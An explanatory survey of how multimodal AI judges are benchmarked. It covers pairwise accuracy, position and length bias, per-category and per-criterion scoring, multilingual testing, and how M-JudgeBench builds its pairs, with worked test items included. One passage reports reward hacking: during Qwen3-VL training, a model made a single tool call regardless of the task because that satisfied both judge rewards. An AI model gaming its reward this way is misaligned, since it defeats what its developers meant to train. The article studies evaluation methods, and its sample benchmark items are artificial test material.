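# Testing Multimodal AI Judges by Capability, and Whether Their Reliability Can Be Measured

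## What a multimodal judge is and how it is tested

A multimodal judge is an AI model that receives an image, a question about it and one or more answers, and assesses how good the answers are. Most judges are multimodal large language models, which take text and images as input and write text as output. They usually assess models of the same kind. Developers use judges to compare models, select training data and steer training, so a judge's mistakes can affect the next model. Researchers therefore now test judges with dedicated benchmarks.

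*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical test item from M-JudgeBench, its benchmark for judges. The item shows a table of national accounts for an invented country and asks for the country's GDP at market prices. One answer correctly gives 863,000, the sum of employees' pay (420,000), gross operating surplus (350,000) and net taxes on production and imports (93,000). The other gives 784,000 because it omits taxes less subsidies on products (79,000). The judge receives the table, the question and both answers, but no answer key. It is told to put the correctness of the final answer first and to reply only "Answer 1 is better" or "Answer 2 is better".

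The arithmetic is correct in both answers, and the same model, GLM-4.5V, wrote both in much the same layout, so little on the surface shows which one is wrong. To choose correctly for the right reason, the judge has to know what GDP at market prices includes and check the answers against the rows of the table. It could also choose correctly by luck, and a single pair is not enough to tell which happened.

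### Why developers use judges

A short program could judge answers to the GDP question by comparing each final figure with the answer key. Many requests have no such key, because there are many good ways to describe a photograph or write a fairy tale based on a painting. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text. They are fast and consistent, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that they miss deeper nuances and do poorly on tasks such as storytelling.

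Human raters can assess open-ended answers, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tried GPT-4 as a substitute. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters matched one another. These experiments used text-only conversations, so the figure may not hold for images. Human evaluation is expensive for images too. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered expert annotators $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark that included college-level questions about images.

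Developers use judges' scores mainly to filter training data, to reward a model during training, and to rank finished models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes all three uses in the development of Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba. Judges derived from the earlier Qwen2.5-VL helped to filter the training data by scoring candidate answers for qualities such as correctness, completeness and accurate use of the image, and the developers kept only answers that met their standards. Judges also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Where fixed rules could not check an answer, a judge compared it with a reference answer, and the judge's score became the reward. Researchers call a judge in this role a reward model. Judge-scored tests also helped to rank the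 finished model against its rivals. On one of them, MM-MT-Bench, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 8.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.4 and GPT-5 7.6.

Filtering training data can give a judge great influence over what a model learns. For the image generator *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a Qwen3-VL judge scored every candidate training image from 0 to 100 on aesthetics, image quality, structural richness and faithfulness to the prompt. Because the judge was biased towards particular digits, the developers had it choose a code for one of four score bands instead of writing a number. They then averaged over the bands, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave to its code. They kept 46% of one collection of photographs and 45% of another after applying cut-offs that included a minimum of 60 for faithfulness to the prompt.

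Using a judge to provide training rewards demands more of it, because the model being trained tends towards whatever scores well, whether or not the developers wanted it. The Qwen3-VL team had this problem when teaching a model to use image tools. One judge rewarded correct final answers and another rewarded coherent reasoning over several steps. In early experiments, the model tended to make a single tool call regardless of the task, because that was enough to earn both rewards. The team had to add another reward for making a suitable number of calls.

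### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Systematic testing of multimodal judges goes back to *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), by Chen, Chen and colleagues. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts, web pages and mathematics problems, and obtained about 17,000 answers from six models. Six of the researchers then rated answers by hand, and eleven models acted as judges in three formats. In scoring, the judge gives one answer a mark from 1 to 5. In pair comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In batch ranking, it ranks several answers from best to worst, without ties.

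GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, came closest to the human raters in every format. Google's Gemini is shown for comparison:

| Format | Measure of agreement with human raters | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | Correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.490 | 0.304 |
| Comparing two, ties included | Share of matching verdicts | 0.636 | 0.509 |
| Comparing two, ties excluded | Share of matching verdicts | 0.773 | 0.615 |
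| Ranking several | Edit distance (0 is perfect) | 0.361 | 0.432 |

The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one ranking into another, divided by the ranking's length. In one of the benchmark's examples, four assistants read the year on a magazine cover. Gemini ranked their answers C, D, B, A, and GPT-4V ranked them C, B, A, D. Turning Gemini's ranking into GPT-4V's takes two edits, removing D and adding it back at the end, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

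Because the measures differ, the table alone cannot show that comparing is easier for a judge than scoring. A simpler yes-or-no check supports that conclusion. Chen and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with each of GPT-4V's judgments, and people agreed with 79% of its comparisons, 70% of its scores and 62% of its rankings.

GPT-4V's verdicts were also inconsistent. The researchers ran the same queries six times, and in about a third of the pair comparisons, no verdict came up in more than half of the runs. This may be partly because they ran GPT-4V at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. When the researchers lengthened answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V's marks rose by an average of 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

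These numbers all describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer judges have come much closer to human raters on some tasks. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators that work from several reference images, compared judges with people on 168 images. On how well a picture followed visual instructions, GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76, while human raters correlated with one another at 0.75. A gap remains in *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents that produce charts and dashboards. Its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.821, which corrects for chance agreement, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.903. Neither benchmark repeats the 2024 tasks, so their results can't show exactly how much judges have improved since GPT-4V, but GPT-4V's 0.490 is out of date as a description of current judges.

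### How researchers test a judge

Many benchmarks for judges use pair comparison. Each item holds a prompt, which includes the image, and a response pair: two answers to the same question, one with the label "chosen" (better) and the other with the label "rejected" (worse). The verdict that the benchmark treats as correct is the gold label. A judge's pairwise accuracy is then

accuracy = (pairs in which the judge picks the chosen answer) ÷ (all pairs).

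Guessing gives 50% on average, so a judge can score about 60% by picking the right verdict for only a fifth of the pairs and guessing on the rest. Some benchmarks make the task harder. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adds a written criterion to every item, since the better answer can depend on what the user wants, and offers a setting in which the correct verdict may be a tie.

Gold labels come from answer keys or from people, and Yasunaga and colleagues used both. For college-exam questions, they sampled ten responses from one model and paired a response that matched the answer key with one that didn't. Experts then read the reasoning behind the correct answers and found flaws so often that the researchers threw out 40% of the samples. Labeling by answer key alone would have marked those flawed responses as "chosen". For open-ended requests, three annotators decided whether each response was correct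 and which of the two was better, and the majority view became the label. When both responses were correct or both were incorrect, the pair tested only preference.

Preference is a less objective standard than correctness. In one example from the 2024 benchmark, the question is who leads the Seattle Seahawks in career touchdowns, according to a bar chart. Both answers name the right player, and one adds who came second. Gemini judged them a tie, while GPT-4V chose the answer with the extra detail. An answer key can't settle which verdict is right, and a human label settles it only by recording what the raters valued.

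The order of the answers also matters, because some judges have a position bias, meaning they prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave text-only judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. Similar answers make this a hard test, but a benchmark that always listed the chosen answer first would give full marks to a judge that always picked the first answer. Putting the answers in random order, as Yasunaga and colleagues did, lowers that judge's score to about 50%. Zheng and colleagues ran every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times, so a judge that always picks the first answer never records a win.

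### Three kinds of judge

A prompted general model is an ordinary multimodal model given written instructions on how to judge, as in the GDP example. A model with a scoring head has an extra output layer that gives each answer a number. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a variant in which the model writes a critique, which the head then scores. A model trained to write verdicts states its preference in words, and *MSRL* (2026) notes that recent versions write out their reasoning before they decide.

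A scoring head that rates each answer separately has no position bias, because the order of the answers cannot affect its scores, but it can still be inaccurate. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a scoring head on a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 59.9% on a benchmark of response pairs, while the same underlying model averaged 64.6% when it wrote its verdicts as text.

### Reliability and validity

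A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is reliable in the strict sense, because it gives the same reading every time. It is not valid, because the reading does not track the weight of the person standing on it. Papers about judges often use "reliable" loosely to mean dependable, which hides this difference. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only judges, sets two conditions for a valid judge. The judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality of an answer unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality.

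A multimodal judge can be consistent without being accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed models images of a simulated agent moving through a grid world and asked whether the agent had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on every run whether the images arrived as one composite picture or separately, but it accepted only 6% of the runs that had succeeded. Its verdicts were consistent because it nearly always answered "failure".

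High pairwise accuracy is better evidence than steadiness, but it can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that models that used only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a text-only benchmark. A judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing what those people meant to assess. How much a judge's flaws matter depends on how its scores are used. Marking every answer five points too low does not change a ranking of models, but it makes a filter with a cut-off at 60 discard good data. A judge used as a training reward has to stay reliable while training pushes the model to exploit any weakness in it. What would a developer have to show about a judge, beyond steady verdicts and a high benchmark score, before trusting its scores for any of these purposes?

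## Judge benchmarks organised by task type, and what they leave out

A developer deciding whether to trust a judge usually starts with its score on a public benchmark. Most of these benchmarks group response pairs by task type, such as captioning, mathematics or image editing, and give the judge's pairwise accuracy for each group.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on general requests, reasoning, and questions that expose hallucination, where a model describes things the image does not show. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga and colleagues) covers six categories, including safety. The answers in both benchmarks are text. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers answers that can contain images: pictures made from a description, edited photographs, stories and guides that mix text with pictures, and solutions to visual problems in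 which the model may draw while it reasons.

| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,250 | 5,211 | 4,000 |
| Categories | Hallucination (749), reasoning (318), general requests (183) | Short visual questions (1,200), reasoning (1,096), safety (1,008), general preference (654), knowledge (630), general correctness (623) | Image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, visual reasoning (1,000 each) |
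| Source of answers | Five existing preference datasets; three commercial models for reasoning | Six models for long answers; existing datasets for most short ones | 23 models and agents |
| Source of gold labels | Existing labels or GPT-4o's drafts, with human checks | Three annotators per item, or answer keys | Three annotators per item, with answer keys for reasoning |

MJ-Bench also covers generated images. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that MJ-Bench divides its pairs into four groups: text-image match, safety, image quality and social bias. Judge Anything (Pu et al., 2025) extends judging to any modality. Chen and colleagues, who built M-JudgeBench, count it among the benchmarks organised by task.

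### How the choice of pairs shapes the scores

Scores for different categories are often not directly comparable, because researchers chose the pairs in different ways. Li and colleagues wanted pairs that strong judges would find hard. For general requests and hallucination, they had four small models each judge a large pool of existing pairs three times, with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three attempts. Annotators then removed pairs with doubtful labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style, which left 932.

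The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two existing datasets, GPT-4o drafted a verdict on each pair of answers, and people checked the drafts. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models in the filter, scored 51.1% on reasoning, about what guessing gives. It scored worse than guessing on general requests (31.6%) and hallucination (19.1%) because the filter had selected pairs that this model got wrong.

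One of Li and colleagues' main conclusions is that judges fail mostly at perception, with error rates above 67% on pairs that depend on whether an object is present or what it is, compared with 41.8% on reasoning pairs. At least some of that difference probably comes from the same filter, since only the perception pairs were filtered to keep those that four small models got wrong.

The safety category of Multimodal RewardBench includes 508 pairs on social bias, with questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. The chosen answer is always "unclear", so a judge that always preferred "unclear" would score 100% without using the photograph. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5% on these pairs and the smaller Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9%. Chen and colleagues left the safety tasks out of their own tests because the chosen answer never varied.

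### How high judges score, and how high people would

Scores on the older benchmarks have risen. GPT-4o got 65.4% of VL-RewardBench's pairs right in 2024, and *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.7% for GPT-5 on the English version. GPT-5's results still vary widely by category. Averaged over the study's 25 languages, it scored 87.7% on reasoning, 83.6% on hallucination and 60.9% on general requests. Its overall average of 81.3% depends heavily on the mix of pairs, because hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark and general requests only 15%. If all three categories counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%.

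On Multimodal RewardBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led in late 2024 with 72.0%. Laskar and colleagues later measured 71.3% for GPT-5-Mini in English, and Chen and colleagues measured 80.1% for R1-Reward, a model trained specifically as a judge. Chen and colleagues left out the safety category, so these scores can't be combined into a single ranking.

For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

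| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

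The newest model tested was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so later judges may do better than those in the table.

Hu and colleagues compare these scores with "over 90%" for humans. The closest measurement they give is agreement among their annotators, which was 95.6% across the three categories other than reasoning. But they calculated that rate after removing about half of the pairs, on which the annotators disagreed strongly, had no clear preference or tied. The annotators' majority votes also supplied the gold labels, so no humans were tested in the way the judges were.

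Another filter removed pairs that were easy for judges. Before any person saw the pairs in those three categories, nine models judged each one in both orders, and the researchers discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. The gap of about 20 points between the annotators' agreement and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy therefore probably overstates how far judges lag behind people on ordinary pairs.

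The older benchmarks offer even less to compare with, because their figures measure agreement between annotators, not how well humans score on the test. Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found an average kappa of 0.70 between annotators. Yasunaga and colleagues found that all three annotators agreed about correctness 75% of the time.

### What a category average hides

Chen and colleagues object to details of how researchers choose pairs. They also argue that sorting by task leaves out the abilities that make a model a good judge, so a low score in a category doesn't show why the judge failed.

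Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers to questions about charts. The correct answer is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Judge A tends to pick the longer answer, and Judge B tends to pick the shorter one.

| | Right when the correct answer is longer | Right when the correct answer is shorter | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |
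| Judge B | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70% |

As a training reward, Judge A would encourage a model to pad its answers, and Judge B would encourage it to leave things out. Neither fault shows in the category score. Splitting the category into bar charts and pie charts would not help, because the faults don't depend on the type of chart. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers is a sensible precaution, but it also makes the two faults cancel out. Li and colleagues found this balance in VL-RewardBench, where the differences in length between chosen and rejected answers centre on zero.

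Some of the visual reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 compare a text-only answer with one that also contains images. On these pairs, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better answer had images and 38.9% of the time when it was text-only. This gap is not visible in its category score of 70.2%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 17.9 points.

Weaker judges come even closer to the invented case. Gemma 3 27B scored 49.4% in the category and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.5%, both close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more or less guessing, with scores between 39% and 52% in every type of pair that Hu and colleagues separated. Gemma 3 27B favoured answers with images, even when they were worse. It was right at least 79% of the time when the better answer had images and about 10% of the time when only the worse answer had them.

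A judge can also score higher on a task-type benchmark without becoming less biased. When Chen and colleagues trained UnifiedReward, an existing judge, on more public preference data, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 75.9% to 81.6%. But its accuracy on M-JudgeBench's tests of length bias stayed at about 25%, half of what guessing would give.

Chen and colleagues propose sorting pairs by the ability needed to judge them correctly, such as comparing long and short answers fairly or noticing a bad step behind a correct result. M-JudgeBench has ten such subtasks. But their argument is stronger against relying on averages than against sorting by task. Hu and colleagues found the preference for images within a benchmark sorted by task, because they knew which answers contained images and split the scores accordingly. Ability categories can also hide opposite faults. Judges A and B would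 still each score 70% in a category called "answers of unequal length", unless it also separated pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer was correct.

### Why task types still matter

Developers use judges for particular tasks, and ability scores from one kind of question may not carry over to another. M-JudgeBench takes its questions from seven existing datasets with known answers. Its scores would be little help to someone who needs a judge that can tell a faithful photo edit from one that also changes the background.

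Accuracy differs between tasks, sometimes in ways that should determine which judge to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied at 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, but Claude scored higher on coding (65.1% to 55.5%) and college-level knowledge (73.9% to 66.3%). Gemini made up the difference mostly on the social-bias pairs. A team that wanted to rank answers to coding questions would have had good reason to choose Claude, but couldn't have learned this from the overall scores.

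Judges' accuracy also varies within a category. In image editing, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 84.6% of the pairs that involved editing text in a picture and 68.5% of those that combined several pictures. Hu and colleagues suggest that text edits give judges a clearer signal than open-ended creative edits do.

Scores on these benchmarks also appear to predict how useful a judge will be. Hu and colleagues had models produce eight answers to each question and used a judge to pick one by knockout tournament, a form of best-of-N sampling. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 32% to 45%. Across seven judges, the correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it picked was above 0.8 for every task. Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between scores on VL-RewardBench and best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a set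 of college-level questions.

These correlations support using the scores to choose between judges. They are weaker evidence that a chosen judge is safe to use as a training reward, because in best-of-N sampling the model writes its answers without learning which answers the judge scores highly.

### Several correct verdicts for one pair

Benchmarks organised by task or by ability usually give each pair of responses one correct verdict. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lets the verdict differ by criterion. For example, if one description of a photograph covers more of the scene but invents a detail, and another is accurate but leaves things out, the first wins on completeness and the second on factuality.

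An ordinary benchmark item has the form (q, a, b, y): the prompt, the two answers and the gold label. In Multi-Crit an item has the form

(q, a, b, {(c₁, y₁), (c₂, y₂), …, (c_K, y_K)}),

where each c is a criterion and each y is the answer that people preferred under that criterion. *Omni-Reward* also gives the judge a written criterion, but Multi-Crit attaches several to the same pair and favours pairs on which they clash. The judge considers one criterion at a time.

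The criteria for open-ended requests are completeness, use of visual detail, factuality, expressiveness and clarity. For reasoning questions, they are visual grounding, logic, factuality, exploration of alternatives and conciseness. Xiong and colleagues removed most pairs with very unequal lengths. They kept a reasoning pair only if both answers were right or both were wrong, so that a judge could not choose between them by correctness alone. They also dropped pairs on which three strong judges agreed. Nine doctoral students then labelled the remaining pairs, with three students assessing each one. The benchmark has 425 pairs and 1,425 labels, and in 315 of the pairs at least two criteria favour different answers.

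Xiong and colleagues use three measures besides ordinary accuracy:

- Pluralistic accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge is right on every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity covers only pairs with conflicting labels. It is the share in which the judge gives different verdicts on at least two criteria that really do conflict, even if it has them the wrong way round.
- The conflict matching rate is the share of all conflicting pairs of criteria for which the judge gets both verdicts right.

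Suppose people prefer answer A for completeness and clarity but answer B for factuality, and the judge picks A for completeness but B for clarity and factuality. The judge fails on pluralistic accuracy because it is wrong about clarity. It passes on trade-off sensitivity because, like people, it picked different answers for completeness and factuality. Its conflict matching rate is one out of two, since it matched people's preferences on the conflict between completeness and factuality but not on the one between clarity and factuality.

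The table below shows the results for open-ended requests, in per cent. The last row is the calculated score for a judge that flips a separate coin for each criterion.

| Judge | Average accuracy per criterion | Pluralistic accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 44.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 | 30.4 | 64.1 | 33.7 |
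| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | about 10 | 50 or more | 25 |

Xiong and colleagues emphasise that pluralistic accuracy was low. o4-mini scored highest on both kinds of task, with 32.8% for open-ended requests and 53.2% for reasoning. Much of this is expected when a judge has to get every criterion right. The open-ended pairs have 3.3 criteria on average, and a judge that is right 70% of the time on each, with unrelated mistakes, would get all of them right in roughly 30% of pairs. So o4-mini's score does not show that judging several criteria at once causes it extra difficulty.

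Trade-off sensitivity is also limited, because random verdicts score well on it. On a pair with three criteria split two against one, coin flips pass 75% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, though a very low score is informative.

UnifiedReward scores very low on both measures of conflict. Its conflict matching rate is 8.4%, a third of what coin flips would achieve, which is only possible if it chooses the same answer under nearly every criterion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, scored 17.3%. A developer who gave UnifiedReward a five-part rubric would mostly get the same overall preference for all five parts.

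The stronger judges also differ in their scores on single criteria. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same average on open-ended requests, at 69.2% and 69.6%, but o3 scored higher on factuality (72.9% to 65.8%) and GPT-4o scored higher on expressiveness (76.2% to 63.2%).

### The same pairs in 25 languages

All of these benchmarks are in English. Laskar and colleagues built MM-JudgeBench to test whether judges do as well in other languages. It is unrelated to M-JudgeBench. It contains more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages, about half from VL-RewardBench and the rest from OpenCQA, a set of open-ended questions about charts.

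The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro translate each question and its two answers into 24 languages, leaving the image unchanged. They then scored the translations with two automatic measures. When a translation scored below 0.75, a person translated it back into English to check it, and the team redid the bad ones and removed any that still fell short. In a sample of about 200 back-translations, a reviewer found major errors in 0.5%. A native Bengali speaker found none in 300 examples.

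The drops were small for the best judges and larger for many others. On the VL-RewardBench half, the lowest scores were often in Kazakh, the only language that the researchers class as low-resource, meaning that little training text exists:

| Judge | English | Kazakh | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 75.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
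| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 53.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2 | 40.1 | 10.1 |

Kazakh is close to the worst case. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 66% to 71% in every other language, and GPT-5-Nano scored higher in German than in English. For most developers, the choice of judge will matter more than the language.

Poor translation could account for part of the drops. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, a larger drop than in Kazakh. The ranking of the Qwen3-VL judges stayed the same, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the exact size of any drop.

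The chart half of the benchmark uses OpenCQA, which has no gold labels, so GPT-5 supplied them. A judge's score there therefore measures agreement with GPT-5. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of a sample of 300. The labels are therefore reasonable, but a judge that made the same mistakes as GPT-5 would still get credit for them.

Laskar and colleagues also ran every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. For the InternVL-3.5 family, this bias on the VL-RewardBench half averaged 15.8 points in English and 31.2 points in the other languages. The family's average accuracy fell by only about three points, so a developer who compared accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

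## How M-JudgeBench turns judging abilities into ten tests

M-JudgeBench groups its 3,712 response pairs by how the two answers differ. The answers may come from the same model or from different models. One may be far longer than the other, or both may reach the correct result while one contains a mistake in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose these differences to match abilities they think every good judge needs.

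### Five abilities and ten subtasks

The M-JudgeBench paper describes a good judge as one that can tell a better answer from a worse one equally well whether their styles match or differ. It treats short and long reasoning fairly. It is not misled by a coherent argument that is factually wrong, and it notices flaws in the reasoning, such as a misread image, an invalid step or a copying mistake. The table matches each subtask to the ability it fits best.

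| Ability | Subtask | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers in the same style | Short reasoning, both answers from one model | 326 |
| | Long reasoning, both answers from one model | 337 |
| Compare answers in different styles | Short reasoning, answers from different models | 297 |
| | Long reasoning, answers from different models | 404 |
| Treat short and long reasoning fairly | Correct short reasoning against incorrect long reasoning | 325 |
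| | Correct long reasoning against incorrect short reasoning | 325 |
| Resist coherent but wrong reasoning | Correct answer with no reasoning against incorrect reasoning | 960 |
| Notice flaws behind a correct result | Misread image | 248 |
| | Faulty logic | 238 |
| | Incidental slip, such as a misspelling or a miscopied number | 252 |

These sizes are inferred from the published accuracies. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.62% on the first subtask, which is 240 pairs out of 326. The sizes add up to the totals Chen and colleagues give for their three categories: 1,364 pairs for comparing reasoning, 1,610 for length bias and 738 for process errors. Gemini's ten scores also convert to 2,404 correct verdicts out of 3,712, or 64.76%, which matches its published overall score. The sizes are therefore very probably right, but the project's GitHub repository, czythu's *M_Judger*, listed no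 data files in March 2026, so the pairs could not be counted there.

Judges A and B, the invented judges with opposite length preferences, would each do much better on one of the two 325-pair subtasks than on the other, which would expose their faults. The score for the whole length category is much less informative because the shorter answer is correct in 1,285 of its 1,610 pairs. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would score about 80%, and one that always picked the longer answer would score about 20%.

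The list of abilities is plausible but rests on intuition. Chen and colleagues present it as a human perspective on judging, but they cite no study of how skilled people judge answers. They also don't test whether each ability is a single skill. If comparing answers in different styles were one skill, a judge should do about equally well at it with short and long reasoning. But MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 69% on the short pairs from different models and 33% on the long ones. Length seems to matter more for that judge than the ability the two subtasks supposedly share.

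### From seed questions to right and wrong answers

The benchmark starts from 3,276 questions with known answers, taken from seven existing datasets. MathVerse supplied 811, MathVision 548, MMMU-Pro 533, MMReason 511, M3CoT 488, MMMU 289 and MMStar 96. MathVerse and MathVision consist of math problems with figures, so at least 41% of the questions are mathematical.

Four models then answered the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 wrote short reasoning, while Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote both short and long. The researchers sampled answers at five temperatures, from 0.01 (almost no randomness) to 2.0 (high randomness), which makes a model more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. GPT-4.1 extracted the final answer from each response for comparison with the answer key, and the researchers paired correct responses with incorrect ones.

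The GDP question is an example of a pair from a single model. GLM-4.5V's two answers differ only over taxes. The correct answer adds both kinds of tax in the table and subtracts both kinds of subsidy:

(16,000 + 84,000) − (2,000 + 5,000) = 93,000.

The incorrect answer counts only taxes and subsidies on production (16,000 − 2,000 = 14,000). Its total is gross value added at basic prices, a real economic measure but not the one the question asked for.

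A number puzzle illustrates the pairs from different models. The picture shows numbers inside triangles (4, 11 and 18), circles (5, 12 and 16) and squares (8, 19 and a question mark). The triangles and the circles each add up to 33, so the missing number is 33 − 27 = 6, which is the answer Gemini 2.5 Pro gave. GPT-4.1 treated the numbers as a sequence. It rejected its first pattern because it gave a negative number, then reached 1 with a rule that the squares do not follow.

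The two answers also differ in style. Gemini's is cheerful and direct, while GPT-4.1's makes false starts and concludes that the answer is "likely 1". A judge could choose correctly here by preferring the more confident answer, although Chen and colleagues intend these pairs to test whether a judge can ignore differences of style. The paper does not report how often each model wrote the correct answer. If Gemini wrote most of the correct answers, a judge that favored Gemini's style would score well. The long pairs have even less variety. Only Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V wrote long reasoning, so all 404 long pairs from different models compare these two.

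Using the same model for both answers removes most of these clues, but differences in temperature may leave one. Higher temperatures make mistakes more likely and can also make the wording odd. If wrong answers came from higher temperatures more often than right ones did, a judge could spot some of them by their wording. Reporting each answer's temperature would have shown whether this was a risk.

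Finally, the researchers kept only pairs in which the chosen response's final answer exactly matched the answer key and the rejected response's did not. This filter protects against pairs with no difference in correctness, but it cannot correct mistakes in the key. The filter as described in the paper cannot have applied to the 738 process-error pairs, because both final answers in those pairs are correct.

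### Planting a mistake behind a correct answer

For the process-error pairs, the researchers chose fairly easy questions that several models consistently answered correctly. They then had a language model rewrite a correct response to include a particular kind of error but keep the same final answer. They told the model to make small changes that people would find hard to notice. The original became the chosen response and the rewritten version the rejected one.

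In one example, the image is a family tree showing who has an inherited disease. Circles stand for females, squares for males, and coloured symbols for people with the disease. The question is how the disease is most likely inherited. Parents 1 and 2 are healthy but have an affected daughter, number 4, and another healthy couple has an affected son. The disease can't come from a recessive gene on the X chromosome, because the daughter would need a faulty copy from each parent, and her father, who has only one X chromosome, would then have the disease too. Both answers correctly identify the disease as autosomal recessive, meaning the gene is on a chromosome other than X or Y and a person needs two faulty copies to be affected.

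The planted error turns the daughter, person 4, into a son, which seriously weakens the argument. If person 4 were male, both affected children would be sons, who could have inherited a faulty X chromosome from their healthy mothers. The family tree would then no longer rule out X-linked inheritance, so the conclusion would be correct but not properly supported. The rewriting model's explanation, that the error hardly mattered because autosomal recessive diseases affect both sexes, leaves out this problem.

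The example is less convincing as a test of visual perception. The rewriting model changed the list of observations but not the later analysis, so the rejected answer calls person 4 a son at the start and a female further down. A judge could find this contradiction without looking at the image. A judge that missed it could still compare the two nearly identical answers, see that they differ on one symbol, and check only that symbol.

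Pairing may therefore make planted errors much easier to find than in ordinary use, where a judge often sees a single answer. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 97% of the M-JudgeBench pairs with faulty logic. *EngTrace* (2025) tested judges on written solutions to engineering problems without showing them an error-free copy. The solutions contained 60 planted conceptual errors, each of which misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digits. Four judges each marked at most about a third of them as errors. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to pairing. Still, a high score on M-JudgeBench's process errors is weak evidence that a judge would find the same errors in a single answer.

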